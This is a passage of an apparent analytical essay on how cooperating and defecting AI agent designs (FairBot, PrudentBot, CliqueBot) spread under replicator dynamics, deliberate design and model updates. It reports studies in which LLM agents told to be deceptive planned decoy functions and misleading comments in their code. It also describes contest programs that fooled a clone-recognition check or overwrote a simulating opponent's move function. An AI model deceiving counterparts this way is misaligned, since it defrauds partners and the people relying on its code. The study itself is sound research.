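A simpler example, a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −2, shows why. Some update rules keep the population in this game cycling forever. Now add a "feeble twin" of scissors, which plays exactly like scissors but always scores slightly less. When scissors is doing well, users of rock and paper who are doing badly can improve by switching to either version, and many choose the twin. Both versions start doing badly again before all the twin's users have moved to scissors. In Hofbauer and Sandholm's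 calculations, where users picked from a list and switched in proportion to the gap in scores, the twin repeatedly reached at least 10 per cent of the population even when it scored 0.31 less than scissors. In a similar game, the twin survived when users imitated others nine-tenths of the time and picked from a list the rest of the time.

For AI agents, a feeble twin could be a FairBot that plays identically to another FairBot but costs slightly more to run. It could persist only if payoffs kept changing, because once they settle, users have time to find the cheaper version. Most of the invasions among the five programs settle, but the cycles of secret handshakes and fakers described earlier don't, so inferior copies might last longer in those cycles.

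None of the five programs is strictly dominated. DefectBot, FairBot and CooperateBot are weakly dominated, meaning that for each of them, another program never does worse and sometimes does better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a weakly dominated strategy can never be evolutionarily stable, but the replicator equation does not always eliminate it. For example, PrudentBot weakly dominates FairBot, but the two do equally well once the CooperateBots are gone.

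### How much the game matters

Even a user who follows one of these rules will usually care about more than the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent's price, speed and skill at other tasks may matter far more than whether it keeps its side of a swap. The selection intensity, $w$ in the Moran process, is how much the game counts relative to these other factors.

Hammond and colleagues regard selection intensity as crucial for predicting outcomes. They use the term for how quickly agents learn successful behaviour from their peers, users adopt or discard agents, and developers produce or replace them. If payoff in the game were the only influence on growth, a lower intensity would only slow the changes in share that the replicator equation predicts, but when other things also affect growth, a low intensity can change which design wins.

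Suppose that payoff in the game counts for 2 per cent of a design's growth and its other advantages count for the remaining 98 per cent. Measure those other advantages in the same points as the game. A rare DefectBot among FairBots earns 2 less per game, which costs it $0.02 \times 2 = 0.04$ in growth. If its other advantages over FairBot come to $b$ points, it spreads when

$$0.98\,b > 0.04,$$

or when $b$ is more than about 0.04. A successful swap is worth 3 points, so a benefit worth little more than 1 per cent of a swap is enough. It could be a slightly lower price or a better-known brand.

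DefectBot's disadvantage also shrinks as it spreads, because FairBots meet fewer partners who cooperate with them. At a share $d$, DefectBot earns $2(1-d)$ less than FairBot. If DefectBot's other advantages are only 0.03 points, it can't invade from a very small share, but it can take over if it starts above about 27 per cent. A large company could reach that share by installing DefectBot for all its customers at once.

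Conclusion 1 is much easier to overturn than conclusion 3. When FairBots make up 1 per cent of a population of DefectBots, they earn only 0.02 points more than the DefectBots, which adds 0.0004 to their growth. A disadvantage a hundred times smaller than the one needed to overturn conclusion 3 would stop them from spreading. But FairBots that are also slightly cheaper or faster avoid the slow start, because those advantages help them from the first copy.

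The 2 per cent figure is only an illustration. Hammond and colleagues note that researchers can measure selection intensity, but that a measurement usually applies only to the population and domain where they made it. A figure for trading agents might therefore tell us little about coding agents. Huynh and colleagues also found that the winning models changed when they made selection weak, but not when they made it stronger.

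### Simulating 512 users

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated adoption more directly than most in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Each of 512 simulated users runs an assistant built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini, and instructs it to be either collective or selfish. Each assistant follows a strategy that its model wrote in advance. For each game and attitude, each model described 512 strategies in words and translated them into Python. Users copy one another's model and attitude, but not the code, so a user who switches receives a new strategy from the set for that model and attitude.

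The assistants play three games, each lasting 20 rounds, in groups of 4 or 64:

- In the public goods game, the game doubles all contributions and shares them equally among the players.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half of the group contributes.
- In the common pool game, players harvest a shared resource that regrows, and can destroy it by taking too much.

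After each generation of games, every user compares payoffs with one random user and copies that user with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\times\text{gap}})$, where the gap is the other user's payoff minus their own. Willis and colleagues scaled payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and set $\beta = 1$, so a user switches 73 per cent of the time when the other user's advantage is as large as possible and half the time when their payoffs are equal. Each user also has a 0.25 per cent chance of changing model at random, and the same chance of changing attitude.

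The table gives average shares of users after 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0 per cent for the worst possible total payoff to 100 per cent for the best.

| | Public goods, groups of 4 | Collective risk, groups of 4 | Common pool, groups of 4 | Public goods, groups of 64 | Collective risk, groups of 64 | Common pool, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, collective | 13% | 6% | 7% | 1% | 1% | 9% |
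| Claude, selfish | 24% | 31% | 1% | 8% | 5% | 38% |
| Gemini, collective | 17% | 4% | 43% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| Gemini, selfish | 27% | 13% | 41% | 16% | 6% | 14% |
| GPT, collective | 9% | 9% | 6% | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| GPT, selfish | 9% | 38% | 2% | 65% | 80% | 29% |
| Welfare | 65% | 57% | 91% | 4% | 23% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish instructions won in all three games and welfare was poor. In groups of 4, collective instructions did better, probably because some small groups happened to contain only collective assistants and earned a lot. The results also depended on the model. Selfish GPT assistants dominated two of the games in large groups but almost disappeared from the common pool game in small ones.

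An instruction can also predict behaviour poorly. When Willis and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 4, 87 per cent of users in the small common pool games ended up with selfish Gemini assistants, yet welfare rose to 94 per cent, the opposite of what the share of selfish prompts alone would suggest. Gemini's selfish strategies evidently managed the resource well in groups of that size.

With $\beta$ at 0.25, selfish users still made up between 64 and 77 per cent of the population in large groups, even though the largest possible payoff advantage raises the chance of switching only from 50 to 56 per cent. Such a small bias can have a large effect over 2,000 generations because nothing else in the model favours one assistant over another. Willis and colleagues left out brand loyalty, switching costs and every other preference unrelated to payoff, which the users in the 2 per cent example do have.

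Willis and colleagues describe their analysis as "structural rather than predictive". It identifies attractors, the mixtures towards which the population tends to move, but does not estimate how long a real population would take to reach them. A generation has no fixed length, so 2,000 generations could represent a few years or several centuries.

The results also don't test the five conclusions. The assistants can't read each other's code. They see only how many others cooperated in the previous round. In a group of 64, an assistant can't cooperate with some members and defect against the rest, whereas FairBot can because it meets opponents one at a time. The low welfare in large groups is expected when cooperators can't exclude defectors.

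### How people change strategies

Willis and colleagues assumed an update rule, whereas Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) tried to measure one in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*. They had 400 students play the Prisoner's Dilemma for money in groups of 16. In 15 of the 25 groups, each student kept the same four neighbours on a grid for 25 rounds and could compare payoffs with them before choosing again. Mutual cooperation paid each player €0.30 and mutual defection paid each €0.10. When only one player defected, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator earned nothing.

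Those 15 groups made 5,760 decisions about whether to keep or change a strategy. At first, 62 per cent of the decisions fitted the rule "copy the most successful neighbour, or keep your own strategy if it did best". The other 38 per cent didn't, though this share fell by about 4 per cent each round. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) cites the 38 per cent as a sign that imitation is too simple a model, and discusses players who learn from their own past results instead.

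Students were more likely to switch to a neighbour's strategy when it had earned more, as the models assume. But they also switched when all four neighbours had made the same move as they had, which left no other strategy to copy. In that situation, cooperators changed to defection 28 per cent of the time (based on only 45 cases) and defectors changed to cooperation 25 per cent of the time (based on 1,400). Traulsen and colleagues treat these switches as random exploration, but admit that some may have been deliberate. For example, a player surrounded by cooperators might defect before the neighbours do. Students didn't simply copy the majority either, since they cooperated less than half the time even when all their neighbours had cooperated.

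So much exploration can overwhelm other effects. Models of players on a grid often predict that cooperators will survive in clusters. In the experiment, no stable clusters formed, and cooperation was about as common in the groups with fixed neighbours as in the ten groups where Traulsen and colleagues reshuffled the neighbours every round.

It would also change conclusion 3. Suppose that at each review a quarter of users choose between FairBot and DefectBot at random, and the rest use proportional imitation with $s = 1/5$. DefectBot then settles at about 32 per cent of the population, rather than taking over or dying out, and the average payoff falls to about 1.9. FairBot earns more than DefectBot throughout, but exploration keeps bringing DefectBots back as imitation removes them.

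People who choose software probably explore less than the students did. The students could freely change their move every round, whereas a company that replaces its agent has to test the new one, connect it to its systems and retrain its staff. This work also makes companies less likely to copy a more successful rival, so it doesn't necessarily make selection stronger compared with chance. The students also chose only between two moves, while a company that switches agents gets a different model, price and set of features along with whatever the new agent does in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

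## Allowing for designs made on purpose

The models so far assume that a new design starts out rare and is made without knowledge of the resident programs. But a developer can read the residents' code first, work out which opponents those programs accept, and write a program that exploits this. A company can also launch a new design on thousands of agents in a day. Both assumptions fail, which strengthens some of the five conclusions and weakens others.

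### What a designer can gain from each program

Barasz and colleagues define unexploitability against every possible program, so the definition covers newcomers that arise by accident as well as those an expert writes after studying FairBot. The table shows the most that any newcomer can earn against each resident.

| Resident | Most a newcomer can earn per game | What the newcomer has to do |
|---|---|---|
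| CooperateBot | 5 | Defect |
| DefectBot | 1 | Defect |
| CliqueBot | 3 | Be an exact copy |
| FairBot | 3 | Cooperate, in a way that FairBot can prove |
| PrudentBot | 3 | Cooperate provably, and provably defect against DefectBot |

Conclusion 3, that DefectBot can't invade a population of FairBots, therefore still holds when agents are designed on purpose. So does the more general result that no newcomer can beat FairBots in such a population.

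Conclusion 4 changes more. DefectBot needs a majority of CooperateBots to make up for what it loses against FairBots. A designer who has read both programs can avoid that loss by writing one that cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot, as PrudentBot does. If 30 per cent of the population are CooperateBots and the rest are FairBots, DefectBot earns 2.2 and fails, while PrudentBot earns 3.6 and spreads.

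A developer who wants a high payoff thus has a reason to write PrudentBot as soon as a few CooperateBots appear, long before DefectBot could invade. If new programs arise at random, PrudentBot is one of countless possibilities and may not appear in time. Deliberate design makes drift less dangerous because exploitable programs give developers a reason to introduce PrudentBot, which displaces them and then cooperates with the programs that remain.

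The same remedy works for the gap in PrudentBot's test, which a gullible program can pass by defecting only against DefectBot's exact text. A designer can write a program that cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against the gullible program, and it will gain on PrudentBots however few gullible programs there are.

### No program is best against all others

Being unexploitable limits how much a program can lose to an opponent, but doesn't guarantee that the program does well. Barasz and colleagues show that no program can earn the highest possible payoff against every opponent. For any program $X$, someone can write an opponent that defects against $X$ and cooperates with everything else, so $X$ scores lower against that opponent than any other program does. More generally, a program can reward or punish any feature of another program's code, however irrelevant.

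The problem remains even among programs like FairBot and PrudentBot, whose moves depend on what they can prove about their opponents' behaviour. If two such programs ever behave differently towards a third, some program of the same kind cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Barasz and colleagues still thought PrudentBot might be "good enough" against the opponents one would expect to meet. They did not expect their two examples of troublesome programs, JustBot and TrollBot, to arise naturally.

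That may be right about random mutation, but people write programs for many different reasons. In a one-shot contest in 2013, one entry cooperated with a rival because the rival's code contained the word "quine".

JustBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent would cooperate with FairBot. It doesn't check whether the opponent would cooperate with JustBot. A programmer might well write JustBot for convenience, because FairBot needs access to its own source code, whereas JustBot can refer to a published copy of FairBot. The two behave identically against every program in Barasz and colleagues' class and get equal payoffs when they play each other, so JustBot could spread among FairBots unnoticed.

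Barasz and colleagues also describe a program that exploits JustBot by cooperating with FairBot's exact text and defecting against everything else. If JustBots make up 10 per cent of a population of FairBots, this program earns 3.2 while FairBots earn 3. The people who lose are those who used JustBot, the convenient version. The program needs no minimum share of JustBots to gain an advantage. But it also defects against copies of itself, so once the JustBots have gone, it earns less than FairBots and declines.

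TrollBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot earns 3 against it, while FairBot, PrudentBot and CliqueBot each earn 1. TrollBots earn only 1 against each other and against everything else except CooperateBots. Selection on payoff would therefore eliminate them, but a designer can keep supplying them despite their low payoffs.

Suppose someone holds TrollBots at 5 per cent of the population, while CooperateBots start at 1 per cent and FairBots make up the rest. CooperateBots earn 0.1 points more than FairBots. After about 45 units of time they are as common as FairBots, and from then on DefectBot can invade. In conclusion 4, CooperateBots needed a long run of luck to spread this far, but a saboteur can make them this common by paying for enough TrollBots. PrudentBots block the attack if they make up more than about 3.3 per cent of the population,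 because CooperateBots then lose more to PrudentBots than they gain from TrollBots.

A company that already runs most of the agents could use a simpler method and deploy a version of FairBot that defects against any program containing a competitor's code. If a share $p$ of agents run this punishing version and the rest run the competitor's FairBot, the punishers earn $1+2p$ and the others earn $3-2p$. These are the payoffs of two incompatible cliques, so the competitor's program disappears if $p$ is above one half, even though it cooperates just as readily. Below one half, the punishers disappear instead. The competitor could avoid punishment by rewriting the offending code if the punishing program checks only the text.

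So PrudentBot's good record against the other four programs is little evidence of how it would do against a program written to harm it. PrudentBot will never cooperate with a defector, but an opponent that is large or wealthy enough can still make it unprofitable to use.

### Agreeing on a way out of defection

Deliberate design helps most with Conclusion 1. Rare recognisers invade DefectBots slowly because they hardly ever meet each other, and a designer can make those meetings more frequent.

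Suppose ten companies each run 1 per cent of the agents in a population of DefectBots. If one of them switches to FairBot, FairBots take about 51 units of time to reach half the population. If all ten switch together, FairBots start at 10 per cent and take only about 5 units. With the monthly reviews assumed earlier, that is about two years instead of 21.

The companies have to choose compatible programs. If each company writes its own CliqueBot, the ten cliques together take about 51 units of time to grow from 10 per cent to half of the population. Even after they have displaced every DefectBot, each clique earns only 1.2 per game, because nine out of ten opponents belong to another clique.

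An agreement matters even more when reading code uses a lot of resources or is unreliable. The readers discussed earlier, which misjudge 12 per cent of opponents, gain on DefectBots only when they make up more than about 8 per cent of the population. A company with 1 per cent of the population would fail if it switched alone, however long it waited, but ten such companies switching on the same day would start with 10 per cent, which is above the threshold.

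Designers can also arrange for their agents to meet. If recognisers play a tenth of their games with one another and the rest at random, they grow from 1 per cent to half in about 13 units. The original model rules this out because it assumes that agents meet at random, but a company can easily choose its suppliers.

### Programs that different people write

An agreement might seem unnecessary if every sensible designer writes a program that cooperates with the others' programs anyway. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* examines whether four published designs do this:

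- FairBot.
- A variant of FairBot that has to prove only that if it cooperates, its opponent does too.
- PrudentBot, with a small change to its test.
- The $\epsilon$-grounded FairBot, which simulates its opponent except when it cooperates outright, with probability $\epsilon$.

Every pair of these programs cooperates, and every pair is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

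PrudentBot needs the change because the simulator sometimes cooperates with DefectBot and so fails the original test. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, PrudentBot would then earn 1.04 and the simulator 0.99, when both could have earned 3. The modified version accepts an opponent that defects against DefectBot with probability at least $\theta$, where $\theta$ must be no higher than $1-\epsilon$. PrudentBot's designer therefore has to anticipate how often other people's programs will make a random move.

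A similar condition applies to the simulator. The proof uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and works for $\epsilon$ up to 2/3. With 5 in place of 4, $\epsilon$ can be at most 1/3. Above that, an opponent can earn more than 3 by defecting now and then.

This is encouraging, because the designs work quite differently. But the researchers who wrote all four came from a small field, knew of one another's work, and shared the goal of cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The compatibility proofs also mostly leave out limits on proof length, although Critch had already shown that two FairBots can cooperate under such limits. Well-meaning designs can fail to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of increasingly cautious FairBots, each needing a stronger proof system than the last to prove that it will cooperate. Any program in the class they study that defects against DefectBot will fail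 to reach cooperation with FairBots far enough along the series.

In a less formal test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write programs that cooperate with opponents whose code resembles their own. The programs could use only simple tools, such as keyword searches and text comparison. In each of ten runs, the model wrote two programs separately, and the two played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

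But both programs came from the same model and the same detailed instructions, which suggested falling back on something like tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move) if the comparison was inconclusive. Two firms with different models and instructions might produce much less similar code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also didn't test these programs against defectors. One heuristic in the instructions was to assume that a very short program is simple and perhaps cooperate with it, and DefectBot is about as short as a program can be. Another was to count the words "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" in the opponent's code, but a designer could easily manipulate that count.

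### Language models that rewrite their programs

The main experiment in the same study is closer to how a developer would respond to a rival. Two copies of the language model Kimi K2 played each other over ten rounds of programming. In each round, both described a strategy in words, then turned it into Python. The programs played ten moves of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game and could read each other's current code. Before the next round, each model received its opponent's last program and the history of play, and could rewrite its own program.

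In the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's colour. Players therefore cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the models one of three objectives. *Payoff maximisers* only had to maximise their own score. *Cooperative* agents had to do so without deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves. *Deceptive* agents could mislead the opponent wherever it helped, including through how their code looked. Each pairing ran ten times.

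Another model, GPT-4o, compared each program with the opponent's previous one. It classified only 9.9 per cent of responses from the second round onward as independent of what the opponent had written. The rest imitated the opponent's program, defended against it, tried to exploit it or tried to mislead its author. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences. Deceptive agents tried to exploit opponents most often, and only they used misleading code with any frequency.

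This is very different from blind mutation, but the 9.9 per cent figure partly reflects the instructions, which told the models to begin by analysing the opponent's last program. A developer without that instruction might pay less attention to rivals. GPT-4o also saw each model's private description of its strategy. This makes a response easier to spot, but it means the figure depends partly on what the models wrote about their own plans.

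In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent noticed that its opponent always headed for a coin according to a fixed rule and never reacted to the code it was shown. The agent decided to predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. It also planned to hide this behind a decoy function and a misleading comment, so that its program would look like a slightly improved version of the opponent's. The finished program predicted the opponent's moves but contained neither the decoy nor the comment.

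The programs made much less use of the opponent's code after the first round. By then the models had a previous program to study, so they could analyze it themselves and write their response into the next version. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, they grew more complicated until the last round.

This matters for the five conclusions because FairBot's security comes from reading its current opponent's source code. A tit-for-tat program relies on later retaliation, so its success is weak evidence of how source-reading programs would do in a one-shot game. A program that responds to the opponent's previous version may do badly if the opponent has just changed its code.

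All three types of agent generally did best against cooperative agents, but the two other types took only moderate advantage of cooperative agents. Deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents in either game.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then put the average payoffs into the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, every starting mixture led to a population of payoff maximisers, so both cooperative and deceptive agents disappeared. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive population were each stable, so which type takes over depends on the starting mixture.

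The last step leaves out what the rest of the experiment studied. Only three types compete, their payoffs never change, and nobody can write a fourth. "Stable" here means that a population resists the other two types, but a developer who studied a population of cooperative agents might find an instruction that beats them. The types are also objectives given to a model, not programs, so the same type can produce a different program in each game. The results fairly summarize how these three prompts did against each other with Kimi K2, but they don't show whether cooperation or deception would survive deliberate attempts to displace it.

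Other work suggests that such attempts often succeed when the residents don't change. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) describes strategies trained against a large collection of published opponents and presents them as the best performers known at the time. In Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, a language model adds one new program per round to Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a virtual computer. The programs became more robust over successive rounds. Neither case tests a program like FairBot, because the opponents in the first couldn't read code and programs in Core War gain nothing by cooperating.

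### Two contests between human designers

People have also written programs to beat each other in contests on the online forum LessWrong. In 2014, eleven programs entered a tournament of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with 100 moves per game. The programs could simulate each other but couldn't read each other's source code. After each round, the lower scorers dropped out. The organiser ran the tournament 1,000 times.

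In 963 of those runs, the same three programs reached the final and cooperated with each other throughout. All three used simulation to check whether an opponent would punish defection. They cooperated if it would and generally exploited it if it wouldn't, which is roughly PrudentBot's policy in a repeated game. DefectBot never survived the first round. The result fits the idea that designers who expect to meet other clever programs will write conditional cooperators. However, one of the winning programmers thought plain tit-for-tat would have done about as well against the same opponents, so simulation may not have contributed much.

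A fourth program won 32 runs by defecting just before the end of a game. The programmer behind one of the top three noticed that the fourth program had given up 2 points to make theirs lose 5. That trade makes sense in an elimination contest, where only the ranking matters, but not for a player who wants a high score. A company that wants to drive out a competitor may have the same incentive.

The second contest, *The Darwin Game* (2020), used selection much like the replicator equation's. Every entrant began with 100 copies of a program. The copies met at random, and each program's share of the total points became its share of the population in the next round. Programs could read their opponents' source code.

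On each turn of the game, which was not a Prisoner's Dilemma, both players chose a number from 0 to 5. If the numbers added up to 5 or less, each player scored their own number. Otherwise, neither scored anything. Two cooperative programs could alternate between 2 and 3, for an average of 2.5 each. Copies of the same program got 2.5 automatically, which favoured any program that took an early lead.

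#### The clone alliance

One entrant, Vanilla_cabs, proposed an alliance of programs that would check each other's code and cooperate only with clones. The programs would treat outsiders fairly at first, then turn aggressive once the alliance had enough members. Entrants could pledge to join on condition that enough others did, and the final list had ten people, including the organiser. An agreed recognition rule like this could speed up the process described in conclusion 1, and the entrants set this one up in about a week.

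Exact copies would all have tied, and the members wanted a chance to win. So the alliance let each member add private code that would run only after a certain round, when the clones would start competing with each other. The recognition check ignored this code, except to make sure it stayed in its place.

An entrant called Multicore joined to break the check. After more than eight hours of work, Multicore found a character that the check treated as the start of a new line but Python did not. This let Multicore's program pass as a clone while running its own code from the first round. The program cooperated with the clones, simulated a few simple programs to exploit them, and gave way to aggressive opponents early on.

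Like Multicore, another member wanted to exploit the code. This member had planned to use an earlier flaw and became a loyal clone only after Vanilla_cabs fixed it. Vanilla_cabs had left that flaw in deliberately to see who would report it. About three people saw the code early, and one of them reported the flaw.

Nobody can fool a CliqueBot that compares complete texts, but the alliance had exempted part of the text from the comparison. The check then had to determine which code controlled the move, as it does in a CliqueBot that compares only its decision rule, and it failed.

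#### Attacking a program that simulates

*The Darwin Game*, in its account of the first two rounds, describes how an entrant called Measure exploited another program in the contest, AbstractSpyTreeBot. AbstractSpyTreeBot chose its moves by running its opponent's code, and its own source was available before the deadline. Measure wrote a program that detected when AbstractSpyTreeBot was running it, then replaced the function that chose AbstractSpyTreeBot's moves with one that always returned 0. Measure's program could then take all 5 points on every turn.

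The $\epsilon$-grounded FairBot could be vulnerable to the same attack, since it also runs its opponent. The proof that it cooperates safely assumes that running a program reveals its move and has no other effect. A developer would need to isolate the simulation from the rest of the agent. The original FairBot doesn't have this weakness, because it searches for proofs about the opponent's code without running it.

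#### Who survived

Multicore's and Measure's programs quickly took the lead. The clones disappeared before round 90, when their private code would have started to run. Measure's program died out in round 436, and Multicore's took over the entire population after round 1,208. In the final results of *The Darwin Game*, the organiser described the contest as a game between "intelligently-designed species, not randomly-generated chunks of code".

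Second place went to a program that never read its opponent's code. It started with 2, then repeated the opponent's last number whenever the two players' last numbers had added up to 5, and otherwise chose partly at random until they did. So a program could do well without attacking other people's code. AbstractSpyTreeBot was also a small part of the field, and one commenter thought Measure gained more from exploiting the simple programs the organiser had added than from exploiting AbstractSpyTreeBot.

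We can't tell from a single contest how often a mimic would win. In an earlier run with a faulty game engine, a member of the alliance came first. The entrants also enjoyed plotting against each other, and had nothing to lose when their programs failed. A company that broke a recognition check to cheat its trading partners might be sued, or at least lose those partners' business. But it could also make money, and it would have far more time to look for a flaw than the week or so that Multicore had.

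The alliance was also unusual in that its members couldn't change their programs after the deadline, so they couldn't repair the check or expel the mimic.

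## Allowing for updates, retraining and delay

Unlike the members of the clone alliance, people who run deployed agents can change them at any time, and often have to because developers keep withdrawing the models the agents use. But in the replicator equation, an agent keeps its design until its user switches to another, every user knows the current payoffs, and the payoff table never changes.

### How deployed agents change

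A model's weights usually stay fixed under a given name. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each Claude model ID refers to one set of weights, and a new version gets a new ID. Behaviour can still shift slightly because Anthropic sometimes changes the software around the model, such as the safety classifiers. Some older models have shorter names that point to the newest version. In 2025, Anthropic typically switched these names to a new version within a week of its release, and advised customers to use the fixed names in finished products.

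A fixed version doesn't last long, however. Under Anthropic's *Model deprecations* policy, customers get at least 60 days' notice before a public model retires, and requests to it fail once it has retired. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026 and plans to retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. The five Sonnet and Opus models it retired between February and November 2026 had lasted 12 to 14 months, counting from the dates in their names.

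OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before shutting down its main models, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. It will shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026. Fine-tuned variants shut down along with the model they came from, so if Rose's company had fine-tuned GPT-5 to follow FairBot's rule, it would have to train another model. OpenAI will stop accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027. It suggests using its coding agent, Codex, to move an agent's code to a new model.

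Complete agents can have retirement dates too. Google scheduled a preview version of its Antigravity agent to shut down on 5 October 2026. Customers can also edit a prompt whenever they like. In a code sample from Microsoft (2026), an agent version consists of a model and written instructions, so a developer can create a new version by changing one sentence.

Customers can also let a vendor decide when to update. Microsoft offers three settings for models on its cloud platform:

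- Stay on the current version until the customer changes it. If the customer never does, the agent stops working when the model retires.
- Move to each new default version when it becomes available. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice.
- Move only when the current version expires.

Google has "latest" names that switch to every new release of a model, with two weeks' notice, while Google Cloud has names that follow only the stable releases. Microsoft runs a model router, which chooses a model for each request. InfoQ (2026) reported that when Microsoft changed the router's list of models in August 2026, customers on the default settings automatically gained two models they had never tested and might have lost four they had been using. Customers who had picked their own list kept it.

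A CliqueBot that compares only code and prompts can miss a change of model. If an agent's code names a router or a "latest" model, the text stays the same when the model changes, so CliqueBot will keep cooperating with an agent that may now behave differently. The difference can be large even if the prompt is the same. Willis and colleagues had three models write strategies for the public goods game with the group's interest in mind. Across all possible histories of a short game, Claude's strategies cooperated 68 per cent of the time, GPT's 67 per cent and Gemini's 39 per cent.

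### Running two versions at once

Now suppose that every agent runs a CliqueBot that compares complete designs, including the model, and that the developer releases a patch. Until everyone has installed it, there are two incompatible cliques. If a share $s$ of agents have updated, they earn $1+2s$ and the others earn $3-2s$, so the average payoff is

$$s(1+2s) + (1-s)(3-2s) = 3 - 4s(1-s).$$

The average falls from 3 to 2 when half the agents have updated, then rises back to 3 as the rest follow. If customers update at a steady rate over a 60-day notice period, the average over the period is about 2.33, and customers lose as much as they would from 20 days of universal defection.

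The first customers to update lose most, dropping from 3 points to about 1, while those who wait lose almost nothing at that stage. If the patch has other benefits worth $b$ points per game, updating is worthwhile only when $b > 2-4s$. Customers therefore have no reason to install a patch worth half a point until 37.5 per cent of agents already have it. So exact matching discourages people from installing patches, even ones that fix a flaw in the matching.

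A retirement date can help if it is the same for everyone, because they can then all switch together. But dates can differ. Amazon Bedrock sets its own retirement dates for Claude models, and Microsoft's three settings can spread the switch over several months for customers of one model. Anthropic also advises customers to move to the recommended replacement as soon as possible. That is sensible advice for most software, but the first CliqueBots to follow it would be worse off.

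One solution is for CliqueBot to accept any program that carries the developer's digital signature. Agents on different versions could then cooperate, provided the developer planned for this from the start, but they would have to trust the developer never to sign a DefectBot. Making the new version cooperate with the old one wouldn't solve the problem, because the old version would still defect. It would earn 5 from each updated agent, which would get nothing.

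FairBot avoids the loss if the two versions can still prove that they will cooperate with each other. Critch proved that this is possible for programs with limited proof searches. In that theorem, a program's search limit grows with the length of its opponent's code, so a patch that makes a program longer also raises its opponents' search limits. The two versions can have different basic limits, as long as both are large enough. All the agents then earn 3, including those that update early.

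The theorem doesn't give a figure for "large enough" that a developer could check before releasing a patch. If the patched version uses a language model to make the decision, FairBots on the old version will probably find no proof and defect, so the update harms FairBots as much as it harms CliqueBots.

### Updating most of the population in one release

Maynard Smith's definition of stability concerns newcomers that start out rare, so CliqueBot's strict stability doesn't protect it against a new design that starts in the majority. Suppose a vendor that runs 60 per cent of all agents changes its CliqueBot's text in one release, so that its agents form a new clique. They start above the threshold of one half and earn 2.2, while everyone else earns 1.8. Under the replicator equation, the new clique reaches 99 per cent after about 3.2 units of time.

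The payoff to the vendor's customers drops from 3 to 2.2 and returns to 3 only as other users join them. But the vendor gains customers, so it might make the change on purpose. It could also do so by accident, for instance by moving all its agents to a new model without realising that CliqueBot compares model names. A vendor with only 40 per cent of agents would not attract other users, since its customers would earn 1.8 and the others 2.2.

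A vendor with 60 per cent of agents could also change the outcome in populations without CliqueBots:

- **DefectBot to FairBot.** The vendor's customers go from 1 point to 2.2 at once, and FairBots reach 99 per cent in about 2.4 units of time. The slow start in conclusion 1 disappears.
- **FairBot to DefectBot.** The vendor's customers now earn 1, and the remaining FairBots earn 1.8. DefectBots lose ground, as conclusion 3 predicts, even though they start with a majority.
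- **FairBot to CooperateBot.** A vendor might do this to save the cost of proof searches. Nothing seems to go wrong at first, because everyone still earns 3. But CooperateBots now make up 60 per cent of the population, so DefectBot can invade. In conclusion 4, they could reach that share only through a long run of chance.

### Acting on old results

The replicator equation also assumes that users respond to current payoffs. In practice they may rely on a leaderboard or a report that is several months old. This delay matters most if two designs each do better when rare, because the population then tends towards a stable mixture of them.

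Let $x$ be the share of one design, and let $x^*$ be its share in the stable mixture. Suppose its payoff lead over the other design is $-m(x-x^*)$, so that $m$ is the number of points by which the lead falls as the design goes from having no users to having all of them. If users act on payoffs from $\tau$ units of time ago, the replicator equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -m\,x(t)\,[1-x(t)]\,[x(t-\tau)-x^*].$$

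Users may keep leaving a design after it has become too rare, because the results they rely on date from when it was too common. They then do the same with the other design, and the shares oscillate.

We can find the delay at which this becomes a lasting problem by looking at small deviations from the mixture. Write $y = x-x^*$ and $k = m\,x^*(1-x^*)$. Near the mixture, the equation is approximately

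$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -k\,y(t-\tau).$$

The oscillation $y = \cos(kt)$ solves this equation when $k\tau = \pi/2$, which means that the delay is a quarter of a full cycle. At that point, small oscillations neither grow nor die out. The critical delay is therefore

$$\tau = \frac{\pi}{2m\,x^*(1-x^*)}.$$

With $x^* = 0.5$ and $m = 2$, the threshold delay is about 3.1 units of time. The population settles back to the mixture if the delay is shorter, and small oscillations grow if it is longer. In *Stability of evolutionarily stable strategies in discrete replicator dynamics with time delay*, Alboszta and Miękisz (2004) credit this threshold to Tao and Wang (1997) and prove a similar result for a population that changes in discrete steps.

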